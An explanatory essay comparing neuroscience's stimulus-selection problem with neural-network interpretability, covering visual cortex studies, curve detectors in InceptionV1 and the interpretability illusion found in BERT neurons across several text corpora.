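# Whether full access to a neural network's weights removes the problem of choosing what to test it on

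## How the choice of stimuli shapes what neuroscientists find

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as images or text, into outputs through a great many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps until the outputs are good enough. Because no one sets these numbers by hand, even the people who built a network usually don't know how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and many of their methods resemble those of neuroscientists, who show an animal a picture or play it a sound and record which cells react.

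What researchers conclude about a system depends on which inputs they choose to present. This stimulus-selection problem has troubled neuroscience for decades. A neuroscientist records from a small share of an animal's neurons, for a limited time and with noisy instruments. A researcher with a copy of an artificial network can read every weight, record everything that happens inside the network, change any part of it, and run any input as often as they like. One view is that this access frees the researcher from the stimulus-selection problem, while the opposing view is that the problem remains because somebody still has to choose the inputs and decide what to look for. Understanding how the problem arises in the study of brains, and how much damage it has done there, makes the dispute easier to judge.

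### Responses, tuning and receptive fields

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuroscientists normally measure a neuron's response to a stimulus as its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, while the stimulus is on the screen or shortly afterwards. If an experimenter shows an animal a grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes) and rotates it through a range of angles, many cells in the visual cortex fire fast at one angle and hardly at all at the others. Neuroscientists call these cells tuned to orientation. Cells can also be tuned to other properties that change their firing rate, such as the direction the stripes drift or how fine they are.

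A receptive field is, loosely, the part of the visual scene that affects a given neuron, together with the way in which it does so. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review from 2005, give the more exact version that most models use. The model neuron has a filter, which is a set of coefficients, one for each point in the image. Multiply the brightness of each point by its coefficient, add up the products, and the total predicts the response:

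r = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the brightnesses of the n points and c₁ to cₙ are the coefficients. An image that resembles the filter gives a large total, so a cell with a long, thin filter responds most strongly to one orientation. This is the standard picture of the simplest cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Since a neuron can't fire at less than zero spikes a second or at an unlimited rate, a second step in the models clips the total at the bottom and levels it off at the top.

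This model is attractive because an experimenter can recover the whole filter in the time an experiment allows. The usual method is to show random noise and average the frames that came just before each spike, which gives the "spike-triggered average". Carandini and colleagues fitted such a model to 100 seconds of recording from a cell in a guinea pig's retina as it responded to a randomly flickering spot of light. The model then accounted for 81% of the variance in the cell's response to new flicker. They add that its performance would fall quickly if one changed almost anything about the test stimulus, beginning with its contrast.

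### Why nobody can test every image

Li (2025), in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, calculates that a toy screen of 10 by 10 pixels, each with 10 possible grey levels, can show 10^100 different images, which is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. At ten images a second, a year of uninterrupted recording would cover about 3 × 10^8 of them. An ordinary monitor can show far more images, and the number of possible videos is larger still.

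So experimenters need assumptions that let a few images stand in for the rest. In *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, Victor (2026), a vision scientist at Weill Cornell Medicine, describes the assumptions they make and where these fail. He treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every independent way in which images can differ. The toy screen has 100 dimensions, one per pixel. If the neuron is linear, meaning that its response to two stimuli added together is the sum of its responses to each, one stimulus per dimension is enough. On the toy screen, the experimenter lights each pixel once to measure the 100 coefficients, and can then predict the response to every other image from the formula above. If a fixed clipping step follows the sum, the experimenter needs a few stimuli per dimension, which is still far fewer than 10^100.

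The experimenter still has to choose the dimensions. They can probe the cell with small spots of light, one position at a time, or with gratings of different fineness. The choice matters quite a lot in practice, though in theory it makes no difference, because a system that is linear for one complete set of patterns is linear for all of them. A tiny spot has to be very bright to produce a response above the noise, and a sudden bright flash is about the worst stimulus for keeping a neuron in the range where it behaves linearly. Gratings change smoothly, and they also let the experimenter check the assumption of linearity. A strictly linear system driven at one frequency produces output only at that frequency, so output at multiples of it is a sign that the assumption has failed.

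Victor thinks that these considerations lose most of their practical use more than one synapse (a connection between neurons) beyond the sense organ. One reason is narrow tuning, since a cell may respond to so few directions in the space of images that testing one axis at a time misses them all. The other is nonlinearity, because the response to a combination may be nothing like the sum of the responses to its parts. For example, a hypothetical cell might fire only when two particular pixels are lit together. An experimenter who lit each of an image's 100 pixels separately would measure zero every time and conclude that the cell was unresponsive, and measuring more carefully would not help.

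Random noise, which varies every pixel at once and favours no set of axes, has worked well for cells in the retina and V1 that have broad tuning and simple nonlinearities. But Victor points out that it misses critical aspects of what drives cells in later visual areas, such as V4. Random frames rarely contain the specific patterns such cells need. Suppose that a cell fires only when 20 particular pixels each fall in the correct half of the grey scale. A random frame meets that condition about once in a million, which at ten frames a second means once every 29 hours. If the condition covers 40 pixels, the average wait is roughly 3,500 years. Pictures of natural scenes are a minuscule part of all possible images, but evolution and development have shaped the visual system to handle them, so they are more likely to include something that makes such a cell fire.

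Better recording equipment does not help with these problems. Victor holds that the same considerations apply "equally well—if not more so" when the experimenter records from a large population of neurons at once. This is relevant to artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit.

### What simple stimuli missed

Mice catch live prey by sight, yet they seem to see very poorly on standard laboratory tests. These tests use gratings, which are patterns of alternating light and dark stripes. Researchers measure a grating's fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs of stripes in one degree of the visual field (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees). In studies with gratings, most cells in mouse V1, the primary visual cortex, responded best below 0.08 cycles per degree, and few responded at all above 0.5.

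In *Flow stimuli reveal ecologically appropriate responses in mouse visual cortex*, Dyballa, Hoseini and colleagues (2018) suspected that gratings had led earlier studies to underestimate how much fine detail mice can see. A mouse running through a field sees short bright and dark segments moving past. The researchers imitated this with videos of drifting dots and short rows of dots, and recorded from V1 in alert mice. The videos contained only fine detail, with peak spatial frequencies between 0.15 and 1.6 cycles per degree. Many cells fired strongly. Among 256 responsive cells in the animals that saw the finest patterns, more than half responded best to frequencies between 0.7 and 1.6 cycles per degree, well above the limit of mouse vision that the grating studies had suggested.

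Fineness alone can't explain this, because Dyballa and colleagues also compared flows with gratings of similar fineness. In that comparison, 50% of the responding cells favoured flows, 43% responded to both without a clear preference, and 7% favoured gratings. When they also included the coarse gratings of 0.04 cycles per degree, the split became 28% for flows, 45% for both and 26% for gratings. The share of V1 cells classed as "grating cells" is therefore 7% or 26%, depending on which gratings were in the set. The spike-triggered average did not reliably predict what a cell preferred. For one cell it predicted a strong response to coarse gratings, but the cell responded weakly to gratings and more strongly to flows.

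The Allen Institute tested as many cells as it could with one standard set of stimuli. According to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, it did this because much of the founding work on vision relied on stimuli that experimenters had tuned by hand to individual neurons, typically in one brain area at a time. The Institute's imaging survey eventually covered over 63,000 neurons in six areas of the mouse cortex. Saskia de Vries led an analysis of nearly 60,000 of them, in mice that watched simple patterns, photographs and film clips, including the opening shot of *Touch of Evil*. Fewer than 10% of the neurons followed the textbook model, according to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably, but in more specialised ways than the classic models predict. The remainder were active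 but did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment.

The 10% figure comes from press material. The researchers sorted cells by which kinds of stimulus they responded to reliably, and "the textbook model" is a looser category than that, so the figure is not the failure rate of one precisely stated model. The unresponsive cells, about 30% of the total by the press account's fractions, seem more informative. Perhaps they do something other than vision, or perhaps they respond to something that never appeared on the screen. The researchers can't tell which from the recordings, and they next looked for new stimuli. Michael Buice, one of the leaders of the study, put together ten hours of clips from nature documentaries.

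Part of the mismatch may just reflect a difference between species, since the classic model came from cats and primates, which see far more sharply at the centre of gaze than mice do. Evidence from monkeys suggests that species is not the whole explanation. In *Context Matters*, Haslinger, Pipa and colleagues (2012) showed natural films to two macaques. They kept the part of the film inside each V1 neuron's classical receptive field identical, while they masked the rest of the picture or ran it backwards. If only the receptive field mattered, the firing would have stayed the same, but for the median neuron it differed during 23% of the film with the mask and 19% with the reversed surround. Mapping a cell with a small bar on a blank screen cannot reveal this effect, because there is nothing around the bar to vary.

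Haslinger and colleagues also report that the whole film, including the surround, accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation in spiking. This monkey figure is not comparable to the 81% for the guinea pig's retinal cell, because it measures how well individual spikes were predicted in windows of 1 to 20 milliseconds, whereas the retinal figure concerns a firing rate averaged over 20 repeats. Badly chosen films are probably not the main reason the monkey figure is low, since Haslinger and colleagues attribute most of the firing to activity in the surrounding network of neurons, which no choice of stimulus would explain.

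### Why vision scientists still use gratings

Vision scientists have good reason to keep using gratings. Victor describes simple stimuli as a library of parts from which an experimenter can build more complex images, and they allow strict tests that show exactly where a model fails. If a cell fires for a grating at one angle but not at another, only the angle has changed, whereas nearly everything changes between one photograph and the next. Researchers know some of the statistics of natural images, for instance that power falls off with roughly the square of spatial frequency, but pictures made to match only that rule look nothing like natural scenes. So when a photograph of a branch makes a cell fire, it is hard to say which of the branch's properties caused it. Dyballa and colleagues chose their drifting dots partly as a compromise, since the dots are closer to nature than gratings and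 easier to control than photographs.

There is also evidence that results from simple stimuli can largely hold for natural ones. Li recorded 3,414 neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input directly from the eye, while mice watched four natural films. A clustering algorithm sorted the cells into 16 groups by their responses to the films. These groups corresponded closely to types that Li had earlier identified with artificial stimuli. In 11 of the 16 groups, just five of those types supplied more than half of the cells. Li concludes that the superior colliculus represents visual information in much the same way whatever the stimulus.

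This finding weighs against the mouse V1 results, though it supports less than the conclusion suggests. The grouping depended partly on where in the picture each cell's receptive field lay. Agreement about which cells belong together also shows less than predicting a cell's response to a new film, which is the test Carandini and colleagues set for claiming to understand the system. Li's data also show that the results depend on which natural films are chosen. Two of the 16 groups responded strongly to a film of a running cat and only weakly to the other three films, so without the cat film those cells might well have seemed to be weak responders.

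Victor thinks the two camps are closer than they sound, because both want to describe a system over a wide range of its inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal machinery. That seems right about their goal, but the results above suggest that their methods suit different tasks, with simple stimuli being good for testing a hypothesis the experimenter already has but poor for discovering new ones.

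### The streetlight problem

The streetlight problem is the general hazard of searching where it is easy to look, and so finding only what is there. Researchers take the name from an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them somewhere else. The problem is broader than the stimulus-selection problem, because experimenters can choose other things for convenience besides inputs.

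In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers studying V1 moved a single electrode through the brain until they found a neuron that responded reliably to some image, and then studied that neuron. They therefore reported on neurons that responded to the kinds of images they used. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute compares this to watching a widescreen film through a few scattered pinholes. Theory also narrowed the search. In a review, Carandini and colleagues recall that the linear receptive field was the standard model until the 1990s, and that it determined which findings counted as surprising and worth publishing. Bruno Olshausen argues in the same review that the field's understanding of V1 is far from complete.

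These biases reinforce one another. If a researcher searches for cells by showing bars, keeps those that respond and then fits a model of bar detection, the model will do well and the data will contain no evidence against it. Without calling the early studies a mistake, De Vries points out that the cells they described turned out to be a very small fraction of the cortex, and that nobody could have learned this from those cells alone.

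### The same choices in an artificial network

Discussing the same problem in artificial networks requires a few terms. A network's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, roughly like the strengths of connections in a brain. A unit is an element inside the network, roughly like a neuron. Its activation is its value for a given input, like a neuron's firing rate for a given stimulus. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a property that a person can name and label, such as "vertical edge" or "written in French". Features and concepts may coincide, but they don't have to. Full access means being able to read all the weights, record all the activations, change any of them and run any input.

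Neuroscientists have to choose which units to record, which inputs to present and which concepts to look for, and full access to a network's weights may not help equally with all three choices. The Allen survey greatly improved on the first by recording tens of thousands of cells, where single-electrode studies had recorded a handful. But its findings were still limited by what its designers had put on the screen. Vision scientists also chose the concepts they looked for, such as orientation, direction and fineness, and they largely missed the cells that responded to flowing grass until somebody thought of testing that stimulus. Some of what drives a neuron may have no name. Victor notes that images synthesised by computer to activate cells deep in the visual system do so better than photographs, and that people recognise natural-seeming features in these images but cannot name them.

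## The case that full access removes the problem

Chris Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) makes the optimistic case. Olah, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, says he knows little about neuroscience but sometimes thinks his own job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He lists six advantages of studying an artificial network instead of a brain and urges his field to exploit them ruthlessly, because even after decades of work, countless brilliant neuroscientists have only started to understand the brain.

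The six advantages Olah describes in his essay help to different degrees with choosing units, inputs and concepts, though he did not write the essay as an answer to the stimulus-selection problem.

### What the six advantages do for units, inputs and concepts

Full access helps most with the choice of which units to study, because a researcher can record all of them on the same input. Olah adds that weight-tying greatly reduces the number of units anyone has to study. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A filter applied on a grid of 112 by 112 positions produces 12,544 units, but these differ only in which part of the image they cover, so understanding one is enough. Olah puts the reduction in early layers at 10,000-fold or more. He compares the roughly 150 million neurons in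 human V1, the primary visual cortex, with about 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. People can study 1,000 neurons one at a time, without having to search with an electrode for a cell that responds.

Full access most obviously lets researchers test a network on more inputs. They often record how every neuron responds to millions of natural images. The recordings contain no noise and the neurons don't tire. If the first images were a poor choice, researchers can test the same neurons on better ones. A neuroscientist who thinks of a better stimulus a year later has usually lost the cell, because probes can't stay in place indefinitely, animals die, and neurons change over time. Any number of people can also study the same artificial network, whereas other laboratories never had the neuroscientist's cell. Olah and his collaborators describe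 unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone who doubts this can test that unit on their own images.

The remaining advantages provide evidence that showing the network more images cannot. Researchers can intervene exactly, silencing one unit and seeing what changes downstream. They can also read the weights, while neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would not tell them how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers also know how each artificial unit computes its value, so in principle they could work out what the network does by reasoning alone. However, in the slides for his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah notes that people can understand the weights only if they understand the neurons that the weights connect. He compares an uninterpreted network to computer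 code in which none of the variables has a definition.

Concepts are the hardest of the three, as Olah himself recognises. Suppose that a neuron fires whenever a photograph contains a dog's head. It might detect the whole head, only a feature such as an ear, an eye or the parting of the fur, or something unrelated that tends to appear in photographs of dogs. More photographs can help researchers choose between these explanations, but only if somebody has thought of the right one. In Olah's words, "we don't know what the space of likely functions a neuron might perform is". So researchers can't just list a couple of hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them.

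Olah's remedy is to optimise an input, starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the image to make the neuron fire more. Nobody has to supply a hypothesis, and he argues that whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. If a complete dog's head appears, with the eyes and ears in the right places, the neuron detects heads. If only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes, and if it had been detecting a watermark, the image would contain one. He adds a caveat about the constraints that researchers use to keep such images legible.

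There is some evidence that researchers with full access to a network's weights find things they weren't looking for. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that initially confused them. These neurons fire when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other contains only coarse patterns. The researchers had not anticipated this feature, though in retrospect it seems a sensible way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The follow-up article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, notes that these neurons also fire at changes in detail where there is no object boundary, so "boundary detector" would have been the wrong name. The researchers could add a concept to their list after seeing the evidence, but they still had to look at pictures of what activated the neurons and decide what the pictures had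 in common.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used many of these methods on ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, without being trained to find curves. Yet each of the ten neurons seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way. No single kind of evidence could support all four claims that Cammarata and colleagues wanted to establish: that curves themselves cause the firing, that curves of many sizes, colours and textures do so, that the neurons have no meaningful second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

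"Curve Detectors" begins with photographs and concentrates on one neuron, 3b:379. Top-activating examples can hide what a neuron does when it fires less strongly, so the researchers sampled images from the whole range of activations. One of them, Cammarata, then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45 degrees away, and images with no curve. The four groups separated cleanly by activation. This makes it unlikely that some other common kind of photograph excites the neuron strongly. An optimised input could not establish this, because it shows only what excites the neuron most.

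The result is less tidy for weak activations. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly, so strong responses to clear curves make up a tiny fraction of the total. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by multiplying its size by how often it occurs. On this measure, an activation of 100 that occurs once in a thousand images counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves then account for 55% of the neuron's output. They think the rest comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They did find faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as something else, and they suggest that the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. That may be right, but it also means that the researchers tended to resolve mismatches between the labels and the neuron's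 activations in favour of their hypothesis.

Another weakness of photographs is that the curves in them belong to objects. Many of the images that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks. Optimised inputs help here, because every run produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety. The researchers also traced individual activations back through the network. Before clipping, the neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so one can calculate exactly how much each earlier unit contributed. These contributions came from the curves in the photographs, so the neuron responds to a clock's round shape and isn't a clock detector.

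To measure how the neurons' response depends on shape, Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, a method borrowed from visual neuroscience. This let them change the angle or the radius while keeping everything else the same. The best drawings drove neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. But the neurons also responded somewhat to straight edges at certain angles, so perhaps they were detecting anything with the right slant. To test this, the researchers drew two straight lines meeting at a corner and rounded the corner step by step into an arc. The strongest response grew at each step, which counts against the "right slant" explanation, although they concede that they could not draw every possible shape.

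In the drawings, barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could also shift the neurons' response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues describe the neurons as fragile, and expect worse cases among the far more numerous images that differ in other ways.

All of these results still depend on images that somebody chose or a search procedure found, but the weights provide a different kind of check. Olah and colleagues examined the 5 by 5 grids of weights that connect simpler curve detectors in the previous layer to those in 3b. Where the earlier and later detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The later neuron therefore fires when small pieces of curve line up along an arc, and earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. This evidence makes it much less likely that the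 neuron responds correctly to every test image for some unexpected reason. Olah and colleagues also saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, though they admit that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

An explanation can fit a network's weights and still be too vague to work. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested its explanation of curve detectors by building replacements for them. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. These hand-written neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The test could easily have failed, so passing it is good evidence that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves. However, the published comparison used drawn curves, so it doesn't show whether the natural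 neurons also respond to something else.

Olah and colleagues say that this evidence rules out a secondary stimulus that is both common and strongly exciting, but doesn't fully rule out a rare one. Cammarata and colleagues give the general principle: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big."

### The argument in steps

Olah does not set out his case as a formal argument, but his essay and the curve studies together suggest one:

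1. Researchers can run any input and record every unit exactly, as often as they like.
2. They can also check a conclusion in ways that don't consist of showing more images, by optimising an input, intervening on the network or reading its weights.
3. If badly chosen inputs have led to a wrong conclusion, at least one of these checks will disagree with it.
4. The checks are cheap enough that somebody will run them.
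5. Everyone can study the same unchanged model, so whoever finds the disagreement can correct the conclusion.

It follows that a poor choice of inputs can mislead researchers for a while but not permanently. This claim is weaker than saying the choice doesn't matter. Neuroscientists also correct one another, as Dyballa and colleagues did when they showed mice flowing dots after years of studies using gratings, so the optimist is claiming that full access makes correction much faster and more reliable.

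Researchers can run any input they like, but they can't run every input. A network that processed a million images a second for a year would get through about 3 × 10^13 of them, a tiny fraction of what even Li's toy screen can show. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that some check will contradict a mistaken conclusion, because the number of images researchers can run isn't enough to support it.

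For that to be true, at least one check has to be free of the choices that produced the mistake. The clocks are an encouraging example, because optimised inputs corrected an impression that photographs had given, but it is less clear that this holds in general. An optimised input might show only some of what a unit responds to. The result of an intervention might depend on which input the researcher was running. And if people must understand neurons before they can understand weights, as Olah's slides suggest, a mistake about the neurons could carry over into the reading of the weights. These are empirical questions, and one direct test of the whole argument is to build a network with a known hidden property and see whether researchers with full access find it.

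A single check usually takes very little computing time, but the number of checks can be enormous. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, cites results showing that, in the worst case, a complete account of a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A set of 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 combinations that could be silenced, so no one could try them all even in the early layers of InceptionV1.

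Human attention is also limited. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that spending months on a single family of neurons may seem concerning if the goal is to understand whole networks. They reply that people can usually grasp a family's main function at a glance, from optimised inputs and dataset examples that take seconds to look up, and that their own first glance at the curve detectors was correct. They therefore treat the slow study as evidence that the fast one is trustworthy. But they had picked curve detectors partly because curves are easy to draw and because the layer is close enough to the input to trace every connection. This looks like a mild case of the streetlight problem, and first glances may be less reliable for neurons without those conveniences. Olah estimated in 2020 that researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including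 about 80% of those in the early layers.

### What researchers have qualified since

Cammarata and colleagues claimed that the curve detectors in layer 3b jointly covered all orientations, but their plots had two large gaps and some smaller ones. They suggested that other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve detectors by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry can involve many neurons. Gorton tested the entries on the same kind of drawn curves. Some matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations where no single neuron did. One of the double-curve neurons split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double one. The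 leftover shrank as Gorton increased the penalty for using many entries at once, which suggests that it was partly an artifact of the method. Gorton calls this a very early report and does not try to show systematically that the examples are typical.

The earlier researchers missed the extra detectors because they examined neurons one at a time, and these detectors are spread over several neurons. It seems significant that their inputs were adequate. The drawn curves covered every angle and showed the gaps clearly. Even with every neuron recorded, the researchers still had to choose which combinations of neurons to examine, and the number of possible combinations is unlimited.

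Gorton's result is a good example of the correction that optimists have in mind. Four years later, a researcher at a different company could return to the same neurons with the same kind of stimuli and a new method. But the version of InceptionV1 that Gorton started from had small errors from a conversion to different software. These errors significantly changed how the network behaved, and Gorton had to fix them so that the neurons matched the originals.

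Olah had anticipated this difficulty in *Zoom In*, where he and his colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and call such neurons a major challenge for their programme. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In slides from the same year, Olah asks whether there are "hidden features" that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. The 2021 essay lists only advantages, so on its own it makes his view seem more optimistic than it was. In a later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. Researchers can have every instruction in such a program and still need to reverse engineer it to learn how it works.

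Olah has nevertheless continued to compare models with brains. In 2026 he gave a keynote by video to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. The talk is not online, at his request, but an attendee describes it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). By this account, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than the brain, and that if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. This is weaker than the claim that full access removes the problem of choosing what to test a model on, since a system can be much easier to study than a brain and still be very hard. He also repeatedly asked the neuroscientists for help understanding the models, which he would have little reason to do if he thought access was enough.

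## The case that the choice of inputs still decides the findings

Optimists about full access expect some check to contradict a wrong conclusion. Sceptics reply that any explanation of a unit is also a claim about inputs that nobody has run through the network. "This neuron detects curves" applies to every image the network could receive, but the recordings behind the claim, however exact, cover only the images researchers chose. Equally good recordings from other images might have led them to a different conclusion.

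### A unit that adds two numbers

Suppose a unit takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 10, and outputs their sum, so both weights are 1. In a language model, x₁ might measure how much a sentence resembles a question about music, and x₂ how much it resembles a news report. Recordings of the unit contain no noise, and anyone can run it on any input.

In one researcher's dataset, x₁ takes every value from 0 to 10 but x₂ is always 1. The activation tracks x₁ perfectly, and the top-activating examples all have x₁ close to 10, so the researcher concludes that the unit detects questions about music. A second researcher's dataset varies only x₂ and gives equally clear evidence that the unit detects news reports. Other datasets would mislead researchers in other ways.

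| What the dataset contains | Activations | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ varies, x₂ stays at 1 | 1 to 11 | The unit detects x₁ |
| x₂ varies, x₁ stays at 1 | 1 to 11 | The unit detects x₂ |
| x₁ and x₂ always equal | 0 to 20 | The unit detects x₁, x₂ or both |
| x₁ and x₂ always total 10 | always 10 | The unit does nothing |

All the activations in the table are correct. The mistake is to conclude that the unit detects x₁ because its activation follows x₁ on these inputs.

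Reading the weights would reveal the mistake here, because both are 1 and x₁ and x₂ already have names. In a deep network, researchers usually have to work out what a unit's inputs mean from examples too, often from the same dataset. A single input with both numbers at 10 would also expose the mistake by producing an activation of 20, but the first researcher has no reason to try it, having seen no sign in the data that x₂ matters. With only two numbers, one could vary both just in case, but a language model's input can differ in far too many ways for that.

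### Neuron 221 in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe the same mistake in a real network. BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Its final layer can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They took the standard model, without further training, and ran 624,712 sentences through it from four corpora (collections of text), which were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

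On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs, since its top sentences were questions about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences were about people taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. The weights were the same for all three corpora. A researcher who had used only one corpus would have had a neat explanation and no sign that anything was wrong.

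To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people examine each set of ten sentences and note any pattern. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences (14%). A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons, so there is no particular reason for it to represent anything a person could name. The result for random directions seems the most worrying, because it means that a clear pattern in the top-activating examples is not even evidence that the researcher has picked a unit that matters to the network.

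Across the four corpora, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average, but the samples are small. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sentence sets, not the number of neurons tracked across all four corpora. If so, the average of 2.5 comes from only a handful of neurons.

### Why one neuron can seem to have several meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion geometrically. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. They distinguish three ways such a space could contain a concept like mathematics.

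- A **global** concept has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one meets more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level** concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus's sentences lie. Elsewhere the same direction may be unrelated to mathematics.
- A **local** concept has no direction at all. Sentences about mathematics sit close together in a cluster, but there is no line along which they steadily become more common.

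A list of top-activating examples cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only the sentences at the far end of the axis. If a cluster of mathematical sentences happens to lie there, the neuron will look like a mathematics detector even if mathematics is only a local concept.

The researchers trace the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy using only the 768 numbers that represent the sentence. The sentences at the far end of an axis therefore come from a different region in each corpus and have different things in common.

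This doesn't explain why there should be any pattern at all. The researchers suggest local clusters as the reason. They compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. If the two sets of distances are similar, the top sentences probably form a cluster. The overlap was low, but it was higher for directions in which annotators had found a pattern than for the others (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). The evidence is weaker within single corpora, and in both Wikipedia corpora the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

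The third cause is the annotators. People are good at finding patterns, including some that aren't there, and they differ in how readily they do it. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

A small set of unusual sentences also recurs across the neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. These sentences don't fully explain the illusion, however, since it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences.

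### What held up in all four corpora

The same study also found evidence that some directions have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model reads) that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted each token in each group. They called a token monotonic if its count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five counts qualify, so chance alone would produce a monotonic result 1.7% of the time. In single corpora, the actual rate was between 23% and 30%.

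About 1.9% of neuron-token pairs were monotonic in all four corpora. Some of these changed direction between corpora, but 0.8% of all pairs rose in all four and 0.8% fell in all four, for a total of about 1.6%, or roughly 11,000 pairs. If trends in different corpora were independent, the rates for single corpora imply that only about 0.06% of pairs would agree in this way. The observed share is around 25 times as high, so BERT clearly has some global directions.

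Of the pairs that show a monotonic trend in any one corpus, only 5% to 7% show the same trend in all four. This is partly because the test is strict. A token with 100 occurrences appears about 20 times in each group, and chance could easily change that count by four or five, enough to hide a real trend. Reversals are less likely to be due to chance, because noise seldom turns a real trend into a clean trend in the opposite direction. Among pairs that showed a trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages, about a fifth rose in one corpus and fell in the other. Between the two Wikipedia corpora, which contain similar text, about 2% did.

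The tokens that most often had a stable trend were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". This suggests that BERT represents some general features of grammar and style in the same way everywhere. These features are much less specific than "questions about the meaning of songs", but the test left out rarer words, so it could not have revealed stable directions for rarer subjects.

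### Testing on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating a study on more than one dataset. A later paper, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), similarly recommends choosing the dataset well or confirming explanations on several. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that researchers can't rely on top-activating examples alone to identify a network's basic units.

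Full access makes this remedy easy to apply. The BERT researchers could run the same 768 neurons on as many corpora as they liked, and they found the illusion only because they used more than one. In that respect their study supports the optimists, who expect researchers to catch such errors sooner or later. But the extra corpora only ruled out the first explanation of neuron 221. They did not show what the neuron does.

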